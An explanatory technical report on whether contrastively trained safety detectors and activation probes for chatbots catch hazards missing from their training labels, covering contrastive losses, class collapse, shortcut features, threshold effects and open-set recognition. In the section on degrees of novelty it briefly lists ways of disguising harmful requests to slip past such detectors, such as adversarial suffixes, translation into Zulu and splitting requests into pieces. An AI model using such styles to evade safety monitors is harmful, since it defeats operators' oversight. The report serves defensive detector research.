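# Whether contrastively trained safety representations generalize to unseen hazards

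## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Companies that offer chatbots and image generators often run a safety detector alongside them, a program that scores each request and blocks or reports high-scoring ones. Suppose a team builds such a detector from labelled examples of fraud, weapons and hate speech, with ordinary requests as the safe examples. Then somebody types, "How could I move small things around my girlfriend's flat so that she stops trusting her own memory?" This is a request for help with psychological abuse, which the team's labelled examples don't cover, and it doesn't mention money, weapons or an ethnic group. Will the detector flag it?

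That depends on what the detector picked up from its examples. Fraud, weapons and hate speech can all hurt people, as can the abuse request, so a score that tracks this kind of harm should go up. But the unsafe examples probably also shared features unrelated to harm, such as certain words, phrasings, or perhaps the formatting of their source file. If the score tracks those instead, the detector will miss the request.

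In this report, a hazard is a kind of harm that a safety system should detect, such as fraud, weapons or self-harm. An unseen hazard is one with no examples in the labelled safety training data. The word "labelled" matters because most detectors start from a model already trained on a large part of the internet. That text very likely included descriptions of psychological abuse, for example, but nobody had marked them unsafe. People who build these systems know about this gap. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, say they built their detector partly because developers usually list risk categories in advance, and such lists may not cover every case.

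### Embeddings and contrastive training

An embedding is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that a model computes to represent an input. It marks a position in space, and inputs with similar embeddings lie close together. Two common measures of closeness are the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the vectors and the angle between them (cosine distance).

General-purpose text embeddings mostly group inputs by subject, so a question about how to spot a forged cheque may lie close to a question about how to forge one. A safety team needs to tell the two apart. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of examples with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. A safety embedding is an embedding trained this way with the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

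The mechanism is a loss, a number that measures how badly the current arrangement fits the labels and that training lowers by adjusting the model's parameters. One of the earliest contrastive losses comes from Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, who worked with images. It takes two inputs at a time. With D for the distance between their embeddings, Y = 0 for a pair that belongs together and Y = 1 for a pair that does not, the loss is

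L = (1 − Y) · ½D² + Y · ½[max(0, m − D)]²

A matching pair adds more to the loss the further apart its two inputs are mapped. A mismatched pair adds to the loss only when its inputs are mapped closer together than the margin, m. Hadsell and colleagues compare this to a system of springs, some of which only attract, while the others only repel and go slack at length m. Both kinds are necessary. With attraction alone, the model could reduce the loss to zero by mapping every input to the same point.

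The triplet loss compares distances with each other instead of with a fixed length. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used it to recognise faces, and Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, brought it to language model safety. Each step takes an anchor a, a positive p with the same label and a negative n with the other label:

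L = max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + m)

Say the anchor is a request for help with a phishing email, the positive is a request for help building a bomb, and the negative is a request for a cake recipe. If the positive lies at distance 0.6, the negative at 0.9, and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.2. The order is already right, since the bomb request is nearer than the recipe, but it is nearer by only 0.3 and the margin demands 0.5. Training goes on adjusting the model until the gap reaches 0.5, at which point the loss is zero and this triplet has no further effect. (*FaceNet* squares the distances, which would make the loss 0.36 − 0.81 + 0.5 = 0.05.)

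If every safe example is a recipe or a homework question, a model can reach zero loss by separating texts with words like "bomb" and "password" from texts without them, and the loss then provides no gradient for learning anything deeper. Schroff and colleagues note that most possible triplets are easy and contribute nothing, so they search for hard negatives, which lie close to the anchor. In a safety setting, a hard negative would be something like a bank's question about how phishing emails work. A model can separate that question from a real phishing request only by using some feature other than the topic. The choice of safe examples therefore strongly affects what the embedding represents.

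Schroff and colleagues prefer triplets to pairs because, they argue, a loss on pairs pushes all of one person's faces toward a single point, whereas the triplet loss lets them spread out as long as other people's faces stay further away.

Many later systems use the supervised contrastive loss, which Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced for image classification. It handles a whole batch of examples at once. For an anchor with embedding zᵢ, the loss is

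Lᵢ = −(1/|P|) · Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ]

The sum over p covers P, the set of other examples in the batch with the anchor's label, while the sum over a covers every other example in the batch. All vectors have length one, so the product zᵢ·zₚ is large when two embeddings point the same way. Each fraction is the share of the anchor's total similarity that goes to one example with the same label, and the loss falls as those shares grow at the expense of the other label. The temperature τ controls how heavily the loss weights the closest neighbours. Khosla and colleagues show that the loss automatically gives most of the weight to hard cases, which are nearby examples with a different label and distant examples with the same label, so these don't have to be searched for as in *FaceNet*.

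All three losses use only the label, not the reason for it. When the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", a phishing request and a bomb request have the same label, and training pulls them together using whatever features reduce the loss. The most convenient common feature might be that both requests would hurt somebody, which is the hope for safety embeddings. The worry is that it might equally be a shortcut feature that merely accompanied the label, or that training might pull all the unsafe examples so close together that the differences between them disappear, which theorists call class collapse.

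### How an embedding becomes a detector

Contrastive training gives each input a position in the embedding space, and a detector has to turn that position into a decision. To do this, Khosla and colleagues freeze the trained model and fit a linear classifier on top of it. The classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Geometrically, this draws a flat boundary through the space, with the inputs classified as "unsafe" on one side.

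One can also do without a classifier and measure distances to class averages. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, proposed this for classes with only a handful of examples. Average the embeddings of the unsafe examples to get a point u, average the safe ones to get a point s, and assign a new input z to whichever is nearer. It looks like a different kind of rule, but Snell and colleagues show that with squared Euclidean distance it is a linear classifier too. For two classes the difference between the squared distances works out as

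‖z − s‖² − ‖z − u‖² = 2(u − s)·z + ‖s‖² − ‖u‖²

because the ‖z‖² terms cancel. The only thing about the new input that affects the score is how far it lies along the line from the safe average to the unsafe one.

Suppose the abuse request from the opening, an unseen hazard, lands in an empty part of the space, far from every training example. A person looking at the map would call it strange, but the score ignores any displacement at right angles to the line between the averages. The request is therefore classified as safe or unsafe according to which side it falls on. Neither rule can report that an input belongs to no known class. Open-set recognition adds that option by classifying the known classes while rejecting inputs from classes absent from training.

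Qiu and Li compare both readings on one contrastively trained encoder. Their distance rule is more flexible than a single average per class. They group the harmful and benign examples into several clusters each, then compare an input's distance to the nearest harmful centre with its distance to the nearest benign centre, so the boundary between the classes need not be straight. The rule still classifies a new hazard by its resemblance to old ones. *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version of this approach, which stores the embeddings of known unsafe prompts and flags any new prompt whose similarity to a stored one exceeds a set level. A request unlike anything in the store therefore passes as safe by default.

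An activation probe is similar but skips the contrastive step. While a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces vectors of internal activations. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to train a small classifier on the activation vectors from one layer at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the user's message, keeping the language model's weights fixed. A representation-based monitor is a probe or any other detector that uses internal activations instead of text.

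Contrastive training changes where inputs sit in the embedding space, whereas a probe only learns a boundary between the language model's existing representations. If a probe trained on fraud and weapons misses psychological abuse, the language model may still represent what the three have in common, and the probe may have learned the wrong boundary. If a contrastive embedding misses it, training may have discarded the relevant information, in which case no boundary could recover it. Results on probes are therefore useful but indirect evidence about safety embeddings. Simko and colleagues' result is even less direct, because they use the triplet loss to retrain the language model itself so that it stops giving usable answers to harmful requests, and their system doesn't flag those requests.

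### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Most studies summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe example scores above a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 1 means that every unsafe example scores above every safe one, and 0.5 is the value expected from random scoring.

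AUROC measures ranking, but a detector in use also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold in the standard way, by choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate (the share of safe inputs that the detector flags), scoring a set of safe prompts, and placing the threshold so that only that share of them exceeds it. The paper uses rates of 5% and, as the stricter setting for real deployment, 1%. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which one in a thousand is unsafe. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector that catches every unsafe request would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day alongside 1,000 real ones.

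A detector that ranks prompts well can still fail badly at a fixed threshold. Suppose every example of a new hazard scores above 95% of safe prompts and below the other 5%. The AUROC is 0.95, which most readers would consider strong. But at a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector catches none of the hazardous examples, because a prompt must score above 99% of safe prompts to be flagged.

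Pooling hazards into one test set can also hide a failure. Suppose nine-tenths of the unsafe examples are fraud, which the detector ranks perfectly, and one-tenth are psychological abuse, on which it is guessing. The overall AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95 again. A single figure for a mixed test set therefore reveals very little about an unseen hazard. The relevant figure is the detection rate for that hazard alone, at a stated false-alarm rate.

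How closely a detector meets its target false-alarm rate depends on the number and source of the safe prompts used to set its threshold. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that with m independent safe prompts, the true false-alarm rate exceeds the target by at most √(ln(2/δ)/2m), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, this bound is 4.3 percentage points, so a target of 1% guarantees only a rate below about 5.3%. The guarantee also assumes that the prompts come from the same source as the traffic the detector will face. Tehabsim and colleagues point out that tidy instruction datasets can differ greatly from what people type into a chatbot, in which case the false-alarm rate on real traffic may be far from the target.

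For unseen hazards, the more relevant point in the same work on local sparsity is that controlling false alarms does not limit the share of unsafe inputs that go undetected. The calculation uses no unsafe examples, so it cannot set such a limit.

### Five degrees of novelty

Papers on safety detectors often report that a system "generalizes", and they mean very different things by it. Any systematic difference between the training data and the data on which a system is tested or used is a distribution shift, and some shifts are far milder than others. It helps to distinguish five:

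1. New wording. The detector trained on requests for phishing emails and now meets a paraphrase of one.
2. New disguise or attack style. The harm is familiar and the packaging is new. The attacks that Tehabsim and colleagues collect include strings of odd characters added to the end of a request, translation into Zulu, and the splitting of a request into innocent-looking pieces.
3. New dataset. The test examples come from a collection that contributed nothing to training, with its own authors, formatting and labelling habits. The harms in it may be old or new.
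4. A harm category left out of training. The researchers remove every labelled example of, say, self-harm, train on the rest and test on self-harm.
5. A kind of hazard that no taxonomy lists.

Only the left-out category and the unlisted hazard directly test generalization to unseen hazards. The other shifts matter because a detector that fails on a paraphrase is unlikely to recognise a new kind of harm, though success on paraphrases is only weak evidence that it can.

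The boundaries are less clear than they look in a list. Fomin tests by leaving out one dataset at a time and also by leaving out whole categories, but these categories are types of attack, such as jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in data that an AI agent reads). Leaving one out therefore tests the model on a new attack style, but not necessarily on a new harm.

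How new a held-out harm is to the detector also depends on how finely the taxonomy divides harms. Do-Not-Answer, a collection of 939 unsafe prompts that Kim and colleagues use, sorts them into 5 risk areas, 12 types of harm and 61 specific harms. If a researcher removes one specific harm, closely related harms remain in the training data, and the detector may only need to recognise the similarity. Removing an entire risk area is a much harder test, but a paper could call either one a "held-out category".

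Nobody can directly test generalization to a hazard that no taxonomy lists, because a test needs examples and somebody has to name the hazard to collect them. The nearest available substitute is to test on a listed category left out of contrastive training. This probably overestimates generalization to unlisted hazards, because listed harms are the ones people have written about most, and the underlying model was trained on that writing.

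### What it would mean to encode the hazard concept

People in this field say that a model "understands" or "captures" harmfulness, but it is hard to know what evidence would count against that claim. The claim is more useful if it leads to predictions. If an embedding encodes the hazard concept, the detector's score changes when the harm changes, even if the wording barely changes, and stays the same when only the wording changes.

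The request about moving small things around the flat ends with "so that she stops trusting her own memory". Changing that ending to "so that she stops tripping over them" removes the harm but keeps most of the sentence, so the score should drop. The score should stay the same if the request is reworded to ask what would convince a tidy person that she is losing her mind, without anyone suspecting, because the harm remains even though almost every word is different.

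A surface correlate is a feature, such as a trigger word, a phrasing or a dataset format, that correlates with the unsafe label but does not make the content unsafe. If a detector relies on one, its score changes when the wording changes but does not change when the harm is removed. Dataset format is the least obvious kind. Fomin points out that many datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so any feature that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. A classifier could do very well by treating everything formatted like the Enron emails as harmless.

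Kim and colleagues give examples of both comparisons. Their matched pair is a harmless question about how to gut a fish and a harmful one that replaces "fish" with "human", so the prompts are alike in topic and wording. The other comparison is between a question about how to bully someone and a request for a sarcastic comment that will hurt someone's feelings, which share few words but have much the same purpose.

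A single matched pair is weak evidence that a detector recognizes harm, because the two prompts must differ by at least one word. A detector might separate the two gutting questions by the word "human" alone, and would then flag a question about the human digestive system. Researchers can address this by using many pairs in which different words distinguish the harmful prompt from the safe one, and by adding safe prompts that contain those words.

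A detector could learn accurate concepts of fraud, weapons and hate speech without learning a general concept of hazard. It could then pass every matched pair on those three subjects and still have no representation that covers psychological abuse. Contrasting concept with surface tends to hide this possibility. Distinguishing such a detector from one with a general concept requires matched pairs from a harm that was absent from training, and experiments that use them are much rarer.

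Passing such tests is also weaker evidence than failing them. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) makes the general case for testing models with small edits that change a text's correct label but keep its incidental features. It acknowledges that the method has only negative predictive power. A wrong answer shows that the model's boundary is misplaced near that example, but right answers cannot show that the boundary is correct, because nobody can test every possible variant of a prompt.

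## Theory: what contrastive training keeps and what it discards

Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that the supervised contrastive loss reaches its minimum if and only if all training examples with the same label share a single embedding, which is called class collapse, and the embeddings for different labels form a regular simplex, in which every point is equally far from every other. With three labels, the simplex is an equilateral triangle. With two labels, it is a pair of opposite points on the sphere, so at this minimum every unsafe training prompt sits at one point and every safe one at the other.

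### Class collapse

The reason lies in the shares that make up the loss. For each anchor, the loss averages −log(share) over the other examples with the same label. Suppose there are four of them. If each has a share of 0.25, the average is 1.39. If the shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is the same but the average rises to 1.61. The anchor therefore does best when it is equally similar to all four, and better still when all four are as close to it as possible and the other label is far away. Every example serves as an anchor in turn, and the only arrangement that suits all of them is one point per label. (The actual proof is harder, because the best arrangement for one batch is not the best for another, and Graf and colleagues had to sum over all possible batches.)

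The theorem assumes that the encoder can map any input to any point on a sphere, that every label has the same number of examples, and that the number of labels is at most the number of embedding dimensions plus one. Collapse can also occur outside contrastive training. Graf and colleagues proved a similar result for cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, when the embeddings have bounded length. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) extends the collapse result to a related contrastive loss.

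The triplet loss is a partial exception. In *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning*, Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) proved that a collapsed arrangement is optimal for a wide family of losses, and is the only optimum when the loss keeps falling as the classes move further apart. The triplet loss stops falling once the classes are separated by its margin, so it can reach zero while each class is still spread out, as Schroff and colleagues argued for faces.

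A fully collapsed safety embedding records one bit about each training prompt, whether it is safe or unsafe. That is enough to classify the known hazards, but it leaves out features that could help with new ones. Psychological abuse, for example, shares deceit with fraud but has little in common with bomb-making. If the embedding recorded deceit, a team could fit a new boundary from a handful of abuse examples. At the optimum, however, the fraud and weapons prompts have identical embeddings, so the embedding can't record which training prompts involve deceit.

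Replacing "unsafe" with finer labels doesn't straightforwardly fix this. Suppose the labels are fraud, weapons, hate speech and safe, with equal numbers of examples. By the same theorem, the optimum now has four equidistant points, so fraud is as far from weapons as it is from safe content. This embedding keeps the distinctions between hazards that the two-label embedding loses, but it discards the features the hazards share, which would be needed to recognize an unseen one.

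All of this concerns the training prompts and doesn't settle whether new prompts collapse too. *Perfectly Balanced* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the use of a frozen, collapsed encoder to tell subclasses apart on new data, as a team might try to tell fraud from weapons. In its theorem, a prediction is correct only if the classifier gives the right subclass at least γ times the probability of the wrong one, for some γ above 1. By this measure, the error rate tends to 100% as the data grow, because the two subclasses have nearly the same average embedding and so get nearly equal probabilities. The theorem assumes that the encoder family is simple enough, relative to the amount of data, that what happens on training examples carries over to new ones.

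Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, showed that collapse on the training set need not carry over to new inputs. They analysed a linear encoder on synthetic inputs, each a sum of a class feature, a subclass feature, an irrelevant feature and noise, with far more dimensions than examples. Every encoder with minimal loss collapses the subclasses in the training set, but some of these encoders still separate the subclasses almost perfectly on new inputs. The one with the smallest weights loses the subclass feature entirely, so no linear classifier on top of it can identify the subclass better than guessing. Xue and colleagues conjecture, but did not prove, that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends toward small-weight encoders because it favours simple solutions.

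### How close real training gets

Training a neural network for a finite time can bring it very near the optimum but doesn't reach it. Graf and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The loss was 824.731 after 100,000 steps and 824.523 after 500,000, compared with a theoretical minimum of 824.487.

A network may learn fine distinctions early in training and lose them later. Xue and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups, and gave it only the group labels. Throughout training, they measured how well a linear classifier could recover the 100 classes from the embedding. Accuracy on these classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy on the 20 groups never dropped. A few classes, including rockets and roads, were much easier to recover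 in the middle of training than at the end. A team that trains a safety embedding until the loss stops improving may therefore lose distinctions between hazards that were present in the embedding halfway through training.

There is also a cheap way to avoid complete collapse, which is to mix in some self-supervised contrastive loss. This loss ignores the labels, pulls together altered copies of the same example and pushes everything else apart. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, derived exactly how much is needed. Let α be the weight on the self-supervised loss and 1 − α the weight on the supervised one. With two labels and many examples of each, their condition for avoiding collapse simplifies to

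α > 2 / (1 + exp(2/τ))

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 0.5 the threshold is 3.6%. At the common setting of τ = 0.1 it is practically zero, although the full formula never lets it fall below one divided by the number of examples per label.

A loss can avoid exact collapse and still leave the examples in each class very close together. Lee and colleagues measured the variance within classes on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. It was 0.014 without any self-supervised loss, 0.021 with α = 0.2, and 0.133 with α = 0.5. Spreading a class out also doesn't guarantee that its embeddings keep useful detail. Chen and colleagues point out that a loss can spread a class out and remain unchanged when one swaps the embeddings of any two examples in it. Such a loss could leave fraud and weapons prompts mixed at random across the unsafe region. Something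 else has to bring similar examples together, and they recommend altered copies of each example or an added autoencoder, a network that has to reconstruct the input from its embedding. Combining an autoencoder with a spreading loss improved subclass accuracy by an average of 11.1 percentage points over five image datasets.

Near-collapse greatly reduced subclass accuracy in Xue and colleagues' experiment, where supervised training left it at 26% and adding an unlabelled loss raised it to 41%. Lee and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they reused their ImageNet-100 networks on eleven other image tasks. Average accuracy was 68.0% for the nearly collapsed network, 69.1% for the best mixture of losses and 63.1% with no supervised loss. One likely reason is that they measured variance at the output of the projector, a small final module that they removed before testing the network on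 the new tasks. A layer before the collapsed one can retain information that the collapsed layer has lost. This suggests an easy precaution for a safety team: fitting the detector on an earlier layer as well as on the final embedding.

### Two encoders with the same loss

Class collapse describes where the training prompts go, and leaves open which feature of a prompt sends it there. Suppose a team has 500 unsafe prompts and 500 safe ones. All the unsafe prompts happen to begin "Give me detailed instructions", perhaps because one contractor wrote them from a template, and none of the safe prompts do. Consider two encoders:

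- The phrasing encoder sends a prompt to the unsafe pole if it has that opening, and to the safe pole otherwise.
- The harm encoder sends a prompt to the unsafe pole if answering it would help somebody do harm, and to the safe pole otherwise.

Each of the 1,000 training prompts has the same embedding under both encoders. Any loss that depends only on embeddings and labels, such as the pair, triplet or supervised contrastive loss, is therefore equal for both. Both also reach 100% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same collection.

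Now a new hazard appears, and 30% of its prompts have the familiar opening. The harm encoder flags all the hazardous prompts, while the phrasing encoder flags only those with the opening. If no safe test prompt has the opening, the phrasing encoder's AUROC is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, since the other 70% of hazardous prompts tie with the safe ones. On live traffic, the phrasing encoder would also flag harmless requests for detailed instructions.

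A third encoder, with accurate concepts of fraud, weapons and hate speech but no general concept of hazard, would reach the same loss as the other two. Which one training produces therefore depends on the training procedure, the starting point and whatever else is in the data.

### Why the easy feature tends to win

Theorists call what happened to harm in the phrasing encoder "feature suppression", meaning that a model uses some of the predictive features in its input and ignores others. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that contrastive losses permit it. Their theorem covers InfoNCE, a self-supervised loss, in the limit of infinitely many negatives, and assumes that features vary independently and uniformly. Under these conditions, for any feature, at least one encoder that erases it and at least one that keeps it achieve the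 minimum loss.

Their experiments suggest that easy features survive at the expense of harder ones. They trained 33 encoders on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture. The encoders with lower loss, the only measure of success that training uses, were better at representing colour, the easy feature, but worse at representing shape and texture. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio embeddings, cites experiments from 2021 in which a few bits of an easy shared feature prevented an encoder from learning a competing feature at all.

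Xue and colleagues partly explain why self-supervised training discards features. When the embedding has too few dimensions for every feature, the small-weight solution keeps the features that vary most between examples and drops the rest. Widening the embedding helped a good deal in their tests. It looks less promising for training with safe/unsafe labels, because the supervised optimum maps the training prompts to only two points, whatever the embedding's width.

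Labels give some protection, since learning a random feature unrelated to the label can't lower a supervised loss. Learning a surface correlate of the label can, though, and the closest theorem about this comes from outside contrastive learning. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a two-layer network trained as an ordinary classifier from small random weights. Each input is a string of d values, all +1 or −1. The true label depends on whether the first two values agree, so neither value is informative alone. Harm is often a bit like this, since "human" and "gut" are innocent words separately but can be harmful together. The third value is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples.

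LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that when exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough (formally, when λ shrinks faster than 1/log d), the trained network is right on nearly every example where the shortcut matches the label and wrong on nearly every example where it doesn't. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if the shortcut weren't there. They also have preliminary evidence that when exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the true rule but retains the shortcut. A detector in that condition would have a harm feature and still give some weight to the phrasing.

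*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression. The learner settles on the rule that minimises the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to record the labels once the rule is known. In the phrasing example, the phrasing rule already predicts every label, so the harm rule saves no bits on the labels. The learner would therefore still settle on the phrasing rule, however many more prompts from the same template it saw.

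Exceptions to the phrasing rule change the total. If 5% of the unsafe prompts lack the opening, recording the labels under that rule takes about 0.145 bits per prompt. If the harm rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), the phrasing rule gives the shorter total description up to roughly 34,500 prompts, and the harm rule does beyond that. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from feature to feature in the order this calculation predicts. They also identify cases where a small dataset helps instead, by keeping a network from learning complicated cues that are unreliable outside the training environment.

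### Hard negatives, hard positives and varied data

The team can add these exceptions on purpose, for instance by including safe prompts that begin "Give me detailed instructions for descaling a kettle". The phrasing encoder sends these prompts to the unsafe pole. In a triplet with an unsafe anchor, an unsafe positive and the kettle prompt as the negative, both of its distances are therefore zero, and the loss is the full margin, m. The harm encoder puts the kettle prompt at the opposite pole, so its loss is zero. The two encoders no longer have the same loss, which is the theoretical case for hard negatives. Simko and colleagues, for example, search for hard negatives when they retrain a language model.

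Hard negatives fix only half of the problem. An encoder could still send a prompt to the unsafe pole only if it is harmful and also has the opening. It would classify every kettle prompt correctly and fit all the original data, but still catch only 30% of the new hazard. To rule this encoder out, the team needs unsafe prompts without the opening, which could be called hard positives. *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, applies this idea in the loss. It gives the greatest weight to same-class pairs that differ only in the misleading cue. This pulls the two versions together and reduces the cue's influence on the embedding, but someone must identify the cue first.

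"Hard negatives" can mean new examples or heavier use of existing ones, and the difference also matters. Jiang and colleagues proved that choosing harder negatives from the same data does not change the collapsed optimum. In their experiments it helped training reach that optimum, and without either hard-negative sampling or normalised embeddings, the class averages occupied too few dimensions. With two labels the averages need only one dimension, so that benefit largely disappears. Sampling also can't supply a safe prompt with the opening if the collection contains none.

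Robinson and colleagues proved, again for the self-supervised loss, that if the positives and negatives always agree on some feature, an optimal encoder erases that feature. In their image experiments, harder negatives improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. If every harmful prompt in a safety dataset were paired with a harmless one on the same topic, the analogous loss would be information about topic. This would remove a shortcut in some cases, but in others it would discard real information about risk. Their remedy, implicit feature modification, shifts the embeddings during training to weaken whichever features currently separate the pairs, and trains on the original and shifted versions together. It improved the representation of colour, shape and texture simultaneously, without requiring anyone to identify the shortcut.

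More varied training classes can have the same effect without a special loss. In *Know Yourself Better*, Xu, Keuper and Kao (2024) trained small image classifiers on blue circles and red rectangles, which can be separated by colour alone. They trained others with red circles as a third class, so that the network had to use shape as well. Then they froze the first layer, retrained the rest on colourless outlines, and tested how well the networks could tell circles from rectangles. The two-class networks were 73% accurate and the three-class networks 83%. With more layers frozen, accuracy fell to 62% and 72%. Even the two-class networks, which didn't need shape to separate their classes, had therefore retained some information about it, mostly in the early layers.

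The equivalent training data for safety would cover a broad range of hazards, with examples written by many people in many styles and labels that force the encoder to distinguish between hazards. Red circles had their own label in this experiment. If a new hazard instead shared a single "unsafe" label with all the others, training would put less pressure on the encoder to learn anything new about it.

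*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) gives a formal argument for keeping more features than the training labels require. It considers a linear model in which two groups of features both predict the label, but only one group will still matter after a distribution shift, and nobody knows which. Given enough data and a strong enough signal, keeping both groups gives the best worst-case error. A team facing unlisted hazards is in much the same position because it doesn't know which features it will need, and class collapse discards features that the training labels don't require.

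### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that matters most for safety embeddings is that the network starts from random weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network begins with no useful features, so it has to learn the true rule from scratch while the shortcut is readily available. A safety encoder usually starts from a pretrained model instead, which is the strongest theoretical reason for optimism about generalization. In the compression account, pretraining makes the harm rule much shorter because the rule can refer to features that already exist. If the rule needed 100 extra bits instead of 5,000, the break-even point in the earlier calculation would fall from 34,500 prompts to about 700.

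But pretraining also makes phrasing easy to read, and no theorem establishes which of the two is easier to read in a given model. Xu and colleagues attribute large pretrained models' good performance on unfamiliar concepts mainly to the breadth of their training data, not to any built-in ability to recognise outliers. Researchers have also measured shortcut features in probes on pretrained language models, so pretraining doesn't guarantee that a probe will avoid them.

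Perfect correlation between phrasing and harm is also rare, at least in collections with several sources, because some unsafe prompts will lack the usual opening. This weakens the most pessimistic results, which require such exceptions to be extremely rare, but a detector could still rely partly on harm and partly on phrasing. It would do well on most tests but lose accuracy on new hazards whose prompts are worded differently.

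Other assumptions also fail, but this matters less. Safety datasets rarely contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, so the exact geometry in Graf and colleagues' theorem may not apply, though training still pulls each class toward collapse. The same paper reports that supervised contrastive training took disproportionately longer than ordinary training to fit randomly flipped labels, which suggests some resistance to arbitrary patterns. That resistance helps little here, because a phrasing shared by every unsafe prompt is among the easiest patterns to learn.

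The theory assumes an unlimited encoder, one that can map any input to any embedding. Such an encoder could fit the training prompts perfectly and place psychological abuse at either pole, and the theorems about the optimum would hold in both cases. Real encoders are more constrained and tend to give related texts related embeddings, which is why anyone expects a detector to handle a new hazard. But which texts count as related depends on the pretrained model and the training set, and the theory accounts for neither. Distinguishing an encoder that tracks phrasing from one that tracks harm requires testing them on prompts whose phrasing and harm would put them at different poles.

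## Open-set recognition: detecting classes absent from training

For more than a decade, computer vision researchers have studied how networks handle inputs from classes absent from training. They train a classifier on some classes of images, then test it on a mixture of those classes and others they held back. For each image, the classifier has to name the correct known class or reject the image as unknown. These experiments are a useful guide to unseen hazards, but most of the classes are objects such as birds, cars and aircraft, and an unfamiliar image is not necessarily dangerous.

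### Open-space risk and rejection scores

Scheirer and colleagues formalised open-set recognition in 2013. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) summarises their account as two risks that a system should reduce together: ordinary error on the known classes, and open-space risk, which is the risk of assigning a known class to regions of the representation space far from any training data for those classes.

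A linear classifier has a lot of open-space risk because each side of its boundary extends indefinitely. Suppose a linear safety detector scores a request 2 points higher as unsafe than as safe. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, converts this difference into an 88% probability of "unsafe". If another input's embedding points in the same direction but is four times as long, the difference is 8 points (assuming the scores have no constant term) and the probability is 99.97%. The detector is more confident about the second input, even though that input may be far from every training prompt.

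To reduce this risk, an open-set system computes a separate score, S(x), that measures how well the input x fits the known classes. If S(x) reaches a threshold, the system assigns x to the most probable known class. Otherwise, it labels x "unknown".

Some systems base S(x) on distance. The Mahalanobis method computes, for each known class,

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the input's embedding, μ is the class average, and Σ is a matrix that records how much the known embeddings vary in each direction. A displacement counts for more if known examples hardly vary in that direction. The system rejects the input if even the nearest class is too far away. Unlike a comparison between a safe average and an unsafe one, this score responds to displacement in every direction.

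Other methods use the logits, the classifier's raw scores for each class before softmax. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that rejecting inputs with a low softmax probability helps somewhat but doesn't solve the problem of fooling images, meaningless patterns that networks confidently classify as real objects. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, use the largest logit instead. If an image from a known class has logits of 12, 6 and 5, and one from an unknown class has 7, 1 and 0, softmax gives both the same top probability, 99.7%, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The largest logits, 12 and 7, still distinguish the two images. This helps because unknown images tend to have shorter embeddings than known ones, and softmax discards much of that information.

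The supervised contrastive loss has a similar drawback because it scales every embedding to length one. Bahavan and colleagues remove the projector that produces those scaled vectors and score the encoder's output, whose length can still vary. A safety team that scores only the normalised embedding would lose the signal that length provides.

### Accuracy on known classes as a predictor

Vaze and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy on their known classes also tend to be better at telling known images from unknown ones. The reverse was plausible, because a network that fits its known classes very closely might lose the information it needs to recognise anything else as different. They trained three methods on standard small-image benchmarks, with five divisions into known and unknown classes for each, and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and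 AUROC for separating known from unknown images.

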